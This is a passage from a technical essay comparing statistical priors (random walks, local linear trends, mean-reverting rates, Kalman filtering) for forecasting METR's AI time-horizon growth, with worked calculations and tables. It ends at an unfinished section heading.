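The reversion speed k determines which simpler method the prior resembles. If k is very large, deviations vanish almost at once and successive deviations are nearly independent, as least-squares line fitting assumes. If k is zero, deviations never fade and the level is a random walk with drift b.

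The difference between these extremes greatly affects forecasts for distant dates. *A Bayesian Time-Varying Autoregressive Model for Improved Short- and Long-Term Prediction* (Berninger, Stöcker and Rügamer, 2020) discusses this for German interest rates. In its notation, a share β of a deviation remains after one step, and the long-run variance is σ²/(1 − β²), where σ² is the variance of one step's shock. The long-run variance is 5.3 times σ² when β = 0.9 and 50 times σ² when β = 0.99. The two values give nearly the same forecasts for the next step, so it is hard to determine from the data which is right.

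They solve this by letting the value to which interest rates revert change over time, and putting a prior on its long-run mean and variance. The data then largely determine the forecasts for the near future, and the prior determines those for the distant future. The expected path can move further from the long-run mean before it turns back.

### A rate that wanders

The next prior moves the random walk from the level to the rate. In yearly steps,

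next level = current level + current rate,
next rate = current rate + shock.

Statisticians call this a *local linear trend* because the path is nearly straight over short periods but its slope changes over longer ones. In continuous time it is called *integrated Brownian motion*, because the rate follows Brownian motion, a random walk with infinitely many tiny steps, and the level adds up, or integrates, the rate.

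If the current rate is g, the expected rate at every later date is also g, and the central forecast for the level is x + gh. Random shocks add a variance of q to the rate every year, so after h years the variance of the rate has grown by qh. For the level, consider a shock that arrives v years before the forecast date. It changes the rate from then on, so by the forecast date it has changed the level by v times its own size, and its contribution to the variance is v² times its own variance. Adding up v²q for all v between 0 and h gives

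variance added to the level = qh³/3.

Doubling the horizon multiplies this variance by eight and the standard deviation by 2.8, whereas the standard deviation of a random walk without drift grows by a factor of 1.4. The average rate over the period is the gain in level divided by h, so its variance is qh/3, a third of the variance of the rate on the final day.

The main weakness of this prior is how much its uncertainty grows. Suppose the current rate is two doublings a year and q is 1. Four years later, the rate has a standard deviation of 2, so there is about a one in six chance that the level is falling by then. The level has a standard deviation of 4.6 doublings, or a factor of about 25 either way. A series of record-setting models cannot fall by definition, so some of these paths are impossible for it. Using a random walk for the logarithm of the rate instead would exclude them, but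 the formulas would be more complicated.

Under a random-walk prior on the rate of progress, anything that speeds up or slows down progress, such as a rise in investment or a new way of training models, changes the pace permanently, and the next change is equally likely to be a speedup or a slowdown.

### The same prior in a smoothing spline

Many people use this prior without knowing it. A *cubic smoothing spline* is a flexible curve f that minimises

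sum of squared errors + λ × integral of (f″)².

The second derivative f″ measures how fast the slope changes, so the integral penalizes bending. The smoothing parameter λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is huge, the curve is the least-squares line, and if λ is close to zero, the curve passes through every point.

Kimeldorf and Wahba in 1970 and Wahba in 1978 showed that this curve is also a Bayesian estimate. As *Bayesian Adaptive Smoothing Spline using Stochastic Differential Equations* (2012) explains, the curve is the posterior mean when the rate is a random walk and all starting levels and starting rates are equally probable beforehand. Informally, the logarithm of a path's prior probability falls in proportion to the integral of (f″)²/q, because changes in the rate are independent shocks with variance q. The logarithm of the likelihood falls in proportion to the sum of squared errors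 divided by r, the variance of a measurement. The most probable path therefore minimises the sum of the two, which is the spline's formula with

λ = r/q.

Although the result is exact, this argument is only a sketch, because a path with a randomly wandering rate has a slope everywhere but no second derivative.

A cubic smoothing spline continues as a straight line beyond the last data point, as *Regression with I-priors* (2017) mentions. Extending the spline therefore projects the estimated current rate forward, and that estimate depends on the smoothing parameter λ.

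Take three yearly levels of 0, 1 and 2.5, so that the series grew by one doubling and then by one and a half. The slope of the spline at the last point is

1.25 + 0.375 / (1 + 9r/q).

With very large measurement errors, the slope is 1.25, the same as for the least-squares line. With no measurement error, it is 1.625, which is higher than the latest yearly step because the fitted rate was still rising during that year. If r is 0.25 and q is 1, the slope is 1.37. All three forecasts are straight lines, and the graph alone does not show that they depend on an assumption about how quickly the rate can change.

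### A rate that returns to a long-run value

In the last of the five priors, shocks still change the rate, but the rate then reverts to a long-run value m. During a short time dt,

change in rate = −k(rate − m) dt + shock with variance q dt.

Statisticians call this the *semi-local linear trend*, and in continuous time the level is an *integrated Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process*, after the two physicists who described the motion of the rate. Without shocks, the gap between the current rate g and m shrinks to exp(−kh) of its size after a time h, so

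expected rate after h = m + (g − m) exp(−kh).

Adding up this expected rate from now until h gives the expected gain in level:

mh + (g − m)(1 − exp(−kh)) / k.

*On the representation of an integrated Gauss-Markov process* (2013) gives the same formula in a different notation. The term mh is growth at the long-run rate. The other term is the lead that the series gains while it is still growing faster than m, and it approaches (g − m)/k. If the current rate is three doublings a year, the long-run rate is two, and k is 0.5 a year, the gap of one doubling a year falls to 0.61 after one year and to 0.37 after two. The forecast approaches a line two doublings above one that grows from today's level at two doublings a year.

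This lead is permanent because only the pace returns to normal after a fast period. That is the main difference from the straight line with mean-reverting deviations, where the series later loses the lead. A temporary burst of investment would produce a permanent lead, as would a new method that runs out of easy improvements.

The variance of the rate after h years is q(1 − exp(−2kh))/(2k), by the same reasoning as for deviations from a line, and it settles at q/(2k). A shock that arrives v years before the forecast date has changed the level by (1 − exp(−kv))/k times its size, so the variance of the level is the sum of q times the square of this factor:

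(q/k²) × [h − 2(1 − exp(−kh))/k + (1 − exp(−2kh))/(2k)].

For horizons much shorter than 1/k, this variance is close to qh³/3, as if the rate were a random walk. For much longer horizons, it grows by about q/k² a year, as if the level were a random walk.

Biologists have found the same change of behaviour in moving cells, where position is the level and velocity is the rate. *Bayesian comparison of Langevin dynamics for cell motility from positional observation* uses this model as its simplest description of a cell that tends to keep its direction. The cell's velocity stays correlated for a time of about 1/k, and over longer times its position behaves like a random walk.

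The forecaster nearly always has to estimate m, which makes the uncertainty larger. The error in that estimate adds its variance times (h − (1 − exp(−kh))/k)² to the variance of the forecast. This term is tiny at first, because the current rate dominates a short forecast, but it later grows roughly as h². A mean-reverting rate therefore makes distant forecasts much more precise only if there is good evidence about the long-run rate.

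### How one prior turns into another

The prior with a mean-reverting rate contains several of the others as special cases. As k approaches zero, the rate stops reverting to m. The factor (1 − exp(−kh))/k approaches h, the expected gain becomes mh + (g − m)h = gh, and the variance of the level becomes qh³/3. This is the forecast from a random-walk rate, and it doesn't depend on m. Jammalamadaka, Qiu and Ning (2018), in *Multivariate Bayesian Structural Time Series Model*, make the same point with a coefficient ρ, the share of the gap between the slope and its long-run mean left after one step. When ρ equals 1, the slope is a random walk.

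When k is very large, the rate returns to m almost immediately. If q grows with k so that q/k² stays fixed at s², the expected gain becomes mh and the variance of the level becomes s²h, so the level follows a random walk with drift m. *A maximum-entropy description of animal movement* (2014) describes this limit for animal movement, where velocity and position correspond to rate and level. If q stays fixed as k grows, the shocks have no lasting effect on the level, which follows a straight line with slope m.

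In the random-walk limit, the variance of the rate at any single moment, q/(2k), becomes infinite. The path is too jagged to have a slope at any point, so a forecast of "the current rate" has no meaning. The average rate over a window of length h is still meaningful. With a known drift, its variance is s²/h, so it becomes more certain as the window gets longer, whereas it becomes less certain if the rate itself follows a random walk.

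Setting m to zero gives the *damped trend* used in exponential smoothing. The expected level is then

x + g(1 − exp(−kh)) / k,

which levels off at x + g/k. *Exponential smoothing like a Bayesian* (2022) writes the model in steps, with a damping factor φ that multiplies the trend each time. The forecast after h steps is the current level plus g(φ + φ² + … + φʰ), where φ corresponds to exp(−k). With φ = 1 there is no damping, and the forecast is the straight line of Holt's linear trend method, which has the same central forecast as a random-walk rate. With φ = 0.8 and yearly steps, all future growth adds up to four times the current yearly rate. A series that is doubling twice a year would gain eight more doublings, a factor of 256, and then stop.

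Forecasters often damp trends to keep them from continuing too long. On a log scale, damping amounts to forecasting that exponential growth will end. A positive m is better for a forecaster who expects growth only to slow down.

In most statistical software, both the level and the rate receive shocks. The level shocks add s²h to the variance of the level. If the rate receives no shocks, it is an unknown constant, and the model is the random walk with drift. A forecaster can therefore include a wandering level and a wandering rate in one model, where the effect of each depends on the size of its shocks.

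### Computing the posterior from uneven points

With real data, the forecaster has to infer the current level and rate from noisy points at irregular dates. For the two priors with a changing rate, a *Kalman filter* does this by processing the points in date order. At each point it computes estimates of the level and the rate, a variance for each, and a covariance, which measures how the errors in the two estimates vary together.

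The first part of the calculation moves the estimates forward to the next date. If the gap is Δ years and the rate is a random walk, the expected level rises by Δ times the rate and the expected rate stays the same. Writing V for the variance of the level, R for the variance of the rate and C for their covariance, the new values are

V′ = V + 2ΔC + Δ²R + qΔ³/3,
C′ = C + ΔR + qΔ²/2,
R′ = R + qΔ.

The observations can be unevenly spaced, because the dates enter only through Δ. If the rate is mean-reverting, the formulas above for the expected rate and level replace the straight-line projection, and the variances also change.

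In the second part, the filter subtracts the predicted level from the new measurement. If the measurement has error variance r, the filter adds V′/(V′ + r) times this difference to the predicted level and C′/(V′ + r) times it to the predicted rate.

Suppose the level is 8 and the rate is 2 doublings a year, with V = 0.16, R = 0.36, C = 0.10 and q = 1. Half a year later the predicted level is 9.0, with V′ = 0.39 and C′ = 0.41. A new model then comes out with a measured level of 9.5 and an error variance of 0.25. The filter raises the level to 9.3 and the rate to 2.3. One measurement half a doubling above the prediction has therefore added almost one doubling to the expected growth over the next three years, on top of the increase in the starting level.

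Setting Δ = h in the formula for V′ also gives the variance of a forecast for time h after the last data point. The first three terms come from uncertainty about the current level and rate, and qh³/3 comes from future shocks. With a short series, h²R is often the largest term for the first year or two of the forecast.

The filter works because the path's past affects its future only through the current level and rate. The level alone would not be enough, since two paths can have the same level but different rates. *Gaussian process priors with Markov properties for effective reproduction number inference* applies the random-walk rate to the logarithm of an epidemic's reproduction number, and credits Wecker and Ansley (1983) with describing the path by both its level and its rate.

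*Gaussian-process regression* gives the same answer in a single calculation. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves in which the levels at any set of dates are jointly normal. The forecaster writes down the covariance between the levels at every pair of dates, adds the measurement errors, and uses the standard formula for a normal distribution to find the expected level at a new date given the observed ones. For a random-walk rate that starts from a known level and rate, the covariance between the levels at dates s and t, with s earlier, is

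q × ½s²(t − s/3).

*Comparison of Bayesian Nonparametric Density Estimation Methods* (2020) uses this formula, together with a straight line for the unknown start, to fit cubic smoothing splines. When s and t are the same date, the formula reduces to the variance qt³/3.

Either method takes a fraction of a second on a handful of points. Gaussian-process regression is more convenient when measurement errors are correlated, as they are for time horizons estimated on the same tasks, because the forecaster can enter the correlations directly. Both methods require normal errors and fixed values for k, q, m and r. The errors aren't normal when a measurement gives only a lower bound, as METR's figures above 16 hours do, and the values aren't fixed when the forecaster is uncertain about them. In either case, the forecaster can simulate many possible paths and parameter values and weight them by how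 well they fit the data.

### Short forecasts and long ones

The usual advice is to model the rate as a random walk for short forecasts and as mean-reverting for long ones. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015) give this advice in *Inferring Causal Impact Using Bayesian Structural Time-Series Models*, where they measure the effect of advertising campaigns by predicting how a series such as website visits would have continued without the campaign.

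They write that the local linear trend adapts quickly to local changes, which helps in short-term prediction. In long-term prediction, the same flexibility often leads to "implausibly wide uncertainty intervals". They offer a more general alternative in which the slope varies around a long-run value, balancing recent information against information from the distant past.

Scott, one of the paper's authors, compares the two models by using each to forecast 360 days of the S&P 500 from five years of daily closing values. The central forecasts are quite similar, but the random-walk slope gives intervals so wide that they include a small chance of the index falling close to zero. The mean-reverting slope gives much narrower intervals, closer to the variation in the five years of data. The documentation of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, contains a similar warning that uncertainty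 about a random-walk slope "compounds quickly".

The advice is sensible, but the stock-market example supports it less strongly than it may seem to. Scott judges the intervals by whether they look plausible, not by comparing them with what the index did next. He also has more than a thousand daily values to estimate the long-run slope and the speed of reversion. Data on five or six AI models contain very little information about either, so narrower intervals would mostly reflect the forecaster's choice of m and k. They would be too narrow if the pace of progress had changed permanently.

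Whether a forecast is long depends on k. If a gap in the rate takes five years to halve, a one-year forecast is short and the two priors give nearly the same level. If the gap halves in three months, a one-year forecast is already long.

### The five priors side by side

In the table, u is the latest deviation from the line, g is the current rate, and k is the speed at which the deviation or the rate reverts. The variances are calculated assuming that the forecaster knows the current level and every parameter except the random walk's drift.

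| Prior | Equation | Assumption about the world | Expected level after time h | Variance of the level after time h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk without drift | next level = level + shock | Past growth is no guide to future growth | x | s²h |
| Random walk with unknown drift | next level = level + d + shock | The average pace is constant and surprises are permanent | x + d̂h | s²(h + h²/n) |
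| Straight line with mean-reverting deviations | level = a + bt + u, with u reverting to zero | The path is fixed and surprises fade | a + b(t + h) + u exp(−kh) | s²(1 − exp(−2kh))/(2k), settling at s²/(2k) |
| Random-walk rate | next level = level + rate; next rate = rate + shock | Changes of pace are permanent | x + gh | qh³/3 |
| Mean-reverting rate | change in rate = −k(rate − m) dt + shock | Changes of pace fade, but the level gained remains | x + mh + (g − m)(1 − exp(−kh))/k | About qh³/3 at first, later growing by about q/k² a year |

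## Why forecasts of the level agree while forecasts of the rate diverge

A prior with a random-walk rate and one with a mean-reverting rate can give nearly the same level for next quarter even though they give very different growth for the years after, because a difference in rate takes time to add up to a difference in level.

Surveys of forecasters show a similar pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records. One question asked for the longest 80 percent time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026. The median answers were 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public, a spread of less than a quarter of a doubling. Another asked when the horizon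 would reach 8 hours, and the medians were 2030 for the experts, 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Since 8 hours is only 1.2 to 1.4 doublings above their forecasts for the end of 2026, the groups must have expected very different growth after that.

The forecasts could agree about the near future and still be wrong. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model whose 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes was already within the range of the three medians.

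### How a gap in the rate becomes a gap in the level

Two cars are travelling side by side at the same speed. One driver holds that speed and the other slowly eases off the accelerator. A few seconds later their speeds differ, but the cars are still almost side by side. The distance between them depends on how large the difference in speed has been and how long it has lasted.

Now let two forecasts start from the same level and the same rate g. If the rate follows a random walk, its expected value stays at g. If it reverts to m at speed k, the share exp(−kh) of the gap between g and m is left after a time h. The two expected rates therefore differ by

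gap in rate = (g − m)(1 − exp(−kh)).

Adding up this gap from now until h gives the difference between the expected levels:

gap in level = (g − m)[h − (1 − exp(−kh))/k].

When kh is small, exp(−kh) is close to 1 − kh + (kh)²/2. Substituting this and keeping the largest terms gives

gap in rate ≈ (g − m)kh,
gap in level ≈ (g − m)kh²/2.

The gap in rate is *first order* in the horizon h, so it grows roughly in proportion to h. The gap in level is *second order*, so it grows roughly with the square of h. Halving the horizon therefore cuts the disagreement about the rate to about half and the disagreement about the level to about a quarter. These approximations overstate both gaps, by 27 percent for the rate and 17 percent for the level when kh is 0.5.

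Brodersen and colleagues write the two priors in discrete steps, which makes the expected levels identical one step ahead. Under either prior, the next level is the current level plus the current slope, apart from random shocks. Mean reversion changes only the next slope, so it cannot affect the expected level until the second step.

The same argument applies to any smooth bend in a trend, upward or downward. If two smooth paths start with the same level and rate but their accelerations differ by a, then after a short time h their rates differ by about ah and their levels by about ah²/2. With mean reversion, the rate starts to fall at a speed of (g − m)k. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes a model of when AI will automate coding and AI research, lists reasons for bends in both directions. Growth in computing power, investment and labour may slow down, but AI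 systems may also speed up AI research. People who disagree about which effect is stronger can still give similar forecasts for the next few months.

### A worked case with METR's doubling times

The shortest and longest doubling times in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) are 88.6 and 196.5 days, which correspond to rates of 4.12 and 1.86 doublings a year. Suppose the faster rate is the current rate g and the slower rate is the long-run rate m.

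According to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The author expects growth to return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) makes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

The post gives no reversion speed, so the table assumes k = 0.5 per year, which halves the gap in about 17 months. If the rate followed a random walk instead, its expected value would stay at 4.12. The numbers illustrate the method and are not a forecast of time horizons.

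| Time ahead | Rate if it reverts | Gap in rate | Gap in level (doublings) | Ratio of levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.86 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 1.02 |
| 6 months | 3.62 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 1.09 |
| 1 year | 3.23 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.4 |
| 18 months | 2.93 | 1.19 | 1.01 | 2.0 |
| 2 years | 2.69 | 1.43 | 1.67 | 3.2 |
| 3 years | 2.36 | 1.76 | 3.27 | 9.7 |

After six months, the expected levels differ by 9 percent. If the horizon starts at 12 hours, the forecast is 50 hours with a random-walk rate and 46 with a reverting one. A typical measurement error of half a doubling is about four times this gap, so measuring a single new model would not be enough to tell which forecast was better. The gap reaches half a doubling only after about a year, when the forecasts are 209 and 150 hours. After three years they are about 63,000 and 6,500 hours.

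The next table shows the effect of other reversion speeds.

| k (per year) | Time for the gap between rate and m to halve | Rate after 1 year | Ratio of levels after 1 year | Time until the levels differ by a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 3.91 | 1.08 | 38 months |
| 0.25 | 2.8 years | 3.62 | 1.2 | 24 months |
| 0.5 | 17 months | 3.23 | 1.4 | 18 months |
| 1 | 8 months | 2.69 | 1.8 | 13 months |
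| 2 | 4 months | 2.16 | 2.4 | 10 months |
| 4 | 2 months | 1.90 | 3.3 | 8 months |

Even if the rate fell to 1.86 immediately, the levels would take more than five months to differ by a factor of two. But if k is 2 or more, the priors give different forecasts of next year's level.

### What counts as close

Gaps in level and in rate have different units (doublings and doublings per year), so comparing their sizes requires a yardstick, such as measurement error or the uncertainty of the forecasts. Relative to the forecasts' uncertainty, the two gaps can be almost the same size.

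Suppose that random shocks add a variance q of 1 to the rate each year, and that the forecaster knows the current level and rate exactly. After six months, the random-walk forecast has a standard deviation of 0.20 doublings for the level and 0.71 doublings a year for the rate. The forecasts from the two priors differ by 0.13 doublings in level and 0.50 doublings a year in rate, or 64 and 71 percent of these standard deviations. Relative to the uncertainty from future shocks, then, the level forecasts are only slightly closer together than the rate forecasts.

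The contrast returns once the current level and rate are uncertain, as they always are with a few noisy points. With the starting variances from the Kalman filter example (0.16 for the level, 0.36 for the rate and a covariance of 0.10), the standard deviations rise to 0.63 for the level and 0.93 for the rate. The same two gaps are now 21 percent of the standard deviation for the level and 54 percent for the rate. Uncertainty about where the series is today therefore hides much of the disagreement about the level, but less of that about the rate.

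Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, compared a linear trend with a damped one on 1,001 series, mostly of sales, economic output and population. One step ahead, the average error was 8.7 percent for the linear trend and 8.3 percent for the damped trend. Two steps ahead, the errors were 10.9 and 10.8 percent. At 18 steps, forecast only for the monthly series, they were 24.8 percent for the linear trend and 21.7 percent for the damped trend.

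Two methods can have equal average errors and still give different forecasts, so these figures support the argument only indirectly. They suggest that the choice of method matters little at short horizons and more at longer ones. Gardner and McKenzie chose the amount of damping to minimise errors one step ahead, but damping has the least effect at that horizon, so those errors provide the least information for tuning k.

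*Trend methods*, a section of a forecasting textbook, warns that a damped trend is indistinguishable from an undamped one when the damping factor φ is close to 1, and it usually keeps φ between 0.8 and 0.98. With φ at 0.98, the damped forecast grows over five steps by 4.7 times the current increase per step, compared with 5 times for the undamped forecast. Over the long run, the damped forecast's total growth approaches 49 times the current increase per step, while the undamped forecast grows without limit.

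### When the level reverts

If the level returns to a fixed line, the forecast of the rate differs from that of a random walk with drift from the first day. Suppose the line rises by 1.86 doublings a year and the latest point is half a doubling above it. If deviations from the line decay exponentially at a rate of 2 per year, 61 percent of the half-doubling is left after three months. The forecast from a random walk with a drift of 1.86 doublings a year keeps all of it.

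If the level follows a random walk, it should rise by 0.465 doublings in three months. If it reverts, it should lose 0.197 doublings of its lead and rise by only 0.268, so the two expected levels differ by 15 percent. Dividing each rise by 0.25 years gives expected rates of 1.86 doublings a year for the random walk and 1.07 with reversion, or doubling times of six and a half months and eleven months.

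If u is the latest deviation from the line, the gap in level at horizon h is u(1 − exp(−kh)), or about ukh when h is small. Dividing by h gives the gap in the average rate, which is about uk. As the horizon shortens, the gap in level in this case therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to h, while the gap in rate stays near uk, which here is one doubling a year.

| Window from now | Average rate if the level reverts | Ratio of levels at the end |
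|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| 3 months | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| 6 months | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| 1 year | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| 3 years | 1.69 | 1.41 |

Over longer windows, the average rates converge again and the ratio of levels stops growing at 1.41, the size of the original lead. With a mean-reverting rate, by contrast, the rates start out equal and move apart. A forecaster whose latest point is unusually high has to decide whether the level or the rate reverts to the mean, because next quarter's growth depends heavily on that choice.

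Checking whether past forecasts were too high or too low on average may not help identify the right model. *Random Walk Forecasts of Stationary Processes Have Low Bias*, a paper on the National Bureau of Economic Research website, considers a series that fluctuates around a fixed value. A random-walk forecast of such a series is wrong in principle, but its errors tend to average closer to zero than those of the correct model. Each one-step error is the next change in the series. Adding up the errors therefore cancels the intermediate values and leaves only the last value minus the first. This difference stays small, so dividing it by a large number of forecasts gives an average close to zero. The individual errors can still be larger than necessary.

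### A rate over which window?

In the last case, the rate of 1.86 under the random walk was an average over three months, because a random walk has no rate at a single moment. The average rate over a window of h years has a standard deviation of s/√h, where s² is the variance that shocks add to the level each year.

The standard deviation of the rate grows without limit as the window gets shorter. With an s of half a doubling, it is 0.5 doublings per year over a one-year window, 1.0 over three months, 3.6 over a week and nearly 10 over a day. With a drift of 1.86 doublings a year, the level has about a 3 percent chance of falling over three months and a 30 percent chance of falling over a week.

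Even in a long record, the estimated rate depends heavily on the window chosen. In the S&P 500 data that Nau analyses, the growth rate is high if estimated from the 1950s and close to zero if estimated from the 1970s. With his estimates of the drift and the monthly variation, a random walk would fall in about 45 percent of months but only 7 percent of ten-year periods.

The reported growth rate of time horizons has varied considerably with the choice of window. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a blog post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the part of 2025 then available. A later Redwood post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, gave roughly three and a half months for 2025. These figures equal 2.0, 2.7 and 3.4 doublings a year. The two estimates for 2025 differ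 partly because the earlier one covers only part of the year, and METR's change of task set may account for some of the remaining difference.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate doubling times. In the simulations in *Doubling time of infectious diseases*, the estimate depended on when the count started and how long the observation lasted.

With a mean-reverting rate, the path is smooth enough to have a rate at every moment, but the reported rate still depends on the window it is measured over. In the example with METR's doubling times, the reverting rate is 3.23 at the end of the first year and averages 3.64 over that year. Two people with the same forecast could appear to disagree if one reported 3.23 as "the growth rate a year from now" and the other reported 3.64 as "the growth rate for the coming year".

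### Turning rates into doubling times

Reports on AI progress usually give doubling times rather than rates, and converting a rate to a doubling time makes a symmetric interval asymmetric. Suppose that a forecaster expects a rate of 1.86 doublings a year, with a symmetric 95 percent interval from 0.26 to 3.46. Dividing 12 months by these rates gives a central doubling time of 6.5 months and an interval from 3.5 to 46 months. The upper end is 40 months above the centre, while the lower end is only 3 months below it.

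A fixed change in the growth rate changes the doubling time more when growth is slow. Reducing the rate from 4 to 3.5 doublings per year lengthens the doubling time from 3 months to 3.4, while reducing it from 1 to 0.5 lengthens it from 12 months to 24. If the interval for the rate includes zero, the doubling time has no upper limit, and paths with negative rates have a halving time instead.

METR's interval for data since 2023, 107 to 161 days around an estimate of 130.8, is nearly symmetric in proportional terms, since each end differs from the estimate by a factor of about 1.2. Measured in days, the interval extends further toward slower growth, but measured in doublings a year, where it runs from 2.27 to 3.41 around 2.79, it extends further toward faster growth. A forecaster using this interval as a prior should therefore make the logarithm of the rate normal, not the rate or the doubling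 time.

Converting the average doubling time to a rate also doesn't give the average rate. If doubling times of 3 and 12 months are equally probable, the average doubling time is 7.5 months, which corresponds to 1.6 doublings a year. But the two rates are 4 and 1 doublings a year, which average 2.5. That average is the expected growth over the next year, so a forecaster who averages the doubling times will predict too little growth. Medians are safer to convert, as long as every plausible rate is positive.

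### Dates move apart with distance

Let D be the distance to a threshold in doublings. With a random-walk rate, the central forecast takes D/g years to get there. With a mean-reverting rate, the time is the value of h that solves

mh + (g − m)(1 − exp(−kh))/k = D.

You can find it with a computer or by trying a few values. The following table uses a starting horizon of 12 hours, a working year of 2,000 hours, and again a current rate of 4.12, a long-run rate of 1.86 and a k of 0.5. As before, the dates only illustrate the calculation.

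| Threshold | Distance (doublings) | Random-walk rate (years) | Mean-reverting rate (years) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 1.7 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 9 days |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 3.8 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 7 weeks |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 7.4 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 6 months |
| 250,000 hours (125 working years) | 14.3 | 3.48 | 5.44 | 2 years |

Each further doubling takes 89 days in the random-walk forecast, while in the reverting forecast the doubling time lengthens toward 197 days. For distant thresholds, each extra doubling therefore widens the gap between the two forecast dates by up to 108 days. These dates are when the central forecasts reach the threshold. The median date of first crossing can be slightly earlier, because some paths reach the threshold and then fall below it again.

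Uncertainty about the starting level shifts every forecast date by the same amount. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a post by a METR employee, gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. At the random-walk rate of 4.12 doublings per year, starting from the bottom of this interval instead of the top delays every crossing by 0.88 years. That delay is about seven times the difference between the two priors for the working month, but less than half the difference for the 125 working years. Better measurements of today's models would therefore improve the forecast of the nearer date much more than that of the distant one.

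### When the levels disagree too

Two forecasters who start with different estimates of the current rate will soon disagree about the level. If their rates differ by d, their levels differ by about dh after h years. Starting from a rate of 4.12 instead of 1.86 makes the level 4.8 times as high after one year.

New data often change the estimate of the current rate. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters shortened their median estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months after METR revised its task set and tested new models. Shortening the doubling time to 4 months raises the rate from 2.2 to 3.0 doublings a year. If the new rate stayed constant, the forecast level would exceed the old forecast by a factor of 1.8 after one year and 5.5 after three.

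The METR employee's own forecasts changed even more. In January 2026, the best model had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth might have been faster, the author set the median forecast at 24 hours. After Opus 4.6 came out in February, Planned Obsolescence raised the guess to more than 100 hours. The January forecast implied about 2.4 doublings a year from five hours, while going from 12 hours to 100 in the remaining ten months requires about 3.7 a year. One strong result raised both the starting level and the rate the author expected.

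Two priors fitted to the same noisy series will rarely give exactly the same estimate of the current rate. A mean-reverting prior treats part of a recent speed-up as already faded or as measurement error, so its estimate tends to be closer to the long-run rate. If this lowers the reverting forecast's starting rate from 4.12 to 3.62, the ratio of levels at six months rises from 1.09 to 1.28, and the ratio at one year rises from 1.4 to 1.8. The second-order result describes only how the priors affect the forecasts after today. Their effect on the estimate of today's rate adds to this, and can be the larger effect over short horizons.

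Strong reversion or a sudden change of pace also ends the agreement early. If horizons grew tenfold a year for six months and then threefold a year, after one year they would be lower by a factor of 1.8 than if the faster pace had continued. The gap in level would grow in proportion to the time since the change rather than to the square of that time.

Over long horizons, the forecasts of the level diverge for any nonzero k, and other knowledge may then rule out one of them. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* gives the example of Tesla, whose revenue grew by about 50 percent a year from 2015 to 2020. At that pace, it would exceed half of the US economy by 2035, so the growth rate will probably fall before then. This argument doesn't show when growth will slow, and it is of very little use for forecasting Tesla's revenue in 2021.

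## Setting the prior's parameters when there are few data points

The worked forecasts of time horizons used a reversion speed k of 0.5 a year and a rate volatility q of 1, but neither number came from data. A series of five or ten points contains some information about the long-run rate m but almost none about k or q, so a forecaster has to get most of the information about all three from other sources.

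### Why k and q are hard to estimate

A rate that reverts slowly looks like a random walk until the record is long. With a k of 0.1, 76 percent of a gap would remain after the 2.7 years between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. If the gap was one doubling a year, reversion would have narrowed it by about a quarter of a doubling a year. Over the same period, shocks with a q of 1 would typically move the rate by about 1.4 doublings a year, which is enough to hide the reversion.

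Suppose the forecaster could watch the rate itself, continuously and without error, and already knew m. The information about k would build up each year by the squared gap between the rate and m, divided by q. The squared gap averages q/(2k), so T years give T/(2k), and

standard error of k ≈ √(2k/T).

With a k of 0.5 and 2.7 years of data, the standard error of k is 0.6, which is larger than k. Reducing it to half of k would take 8/k years of data. Here that is 16 years, almost 12 times as long as a gap takes to halve. Testing more models within the same 2.7 years would not help, because the standard error depends on the length of the record, not the number of models tested.

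Measurement error is the main obstacle to estimating q. For three points a year apart, the bend D is the first level minus twice the middle level plus the last. D is zero if the rate is constant and the measurements are exact. Measurement errors with variance r add r + 4r + r = 6r to the variance of D, which is 1.5 if the errors have a standard deviation of half a doubling. A wandering rate adds 2q/3, or 0.67 for a q of 1. If the points are half a year apart, the rate's contribution falls to 0.08, while the errors still contribute 1.5.

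The usual estimate of q is the value that makes the data most probable. For three yearly points this is

best-fitting q = (D² − 1.5) / 0.67,

or zero when the formula gives a negative number, since a variance cannot be negative. The next table shows how often that happens.

| True q | Variance of D | Chance that the best-fitting q is exactly zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 1.57 | 67% |
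| 1 | 2.17 | 59% |
| 4 | 4.17 | 45% |

Econometricians call this the *pile-up problem*, because a large share of the estimates pile up at zero even when the true value is not zero. An estimate of zero is therefore very weak evidence that the rate is constant. A forecaster who accepts it will forecast a straight line, with an interval that doesn't allow for future changes in the rate. More points reduce the problem, but it remains as long as the shocks to the rate are small compared with the errors.

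Keeping several values of q and weighting them by Bayes' rule is safer. If 0.1, 1 and 4 are equally probable beforehand and D is one doubling, their posterior probabilities are 37, 35 and 28 percent, little changed from the prior's one third each.

### How long learning can take

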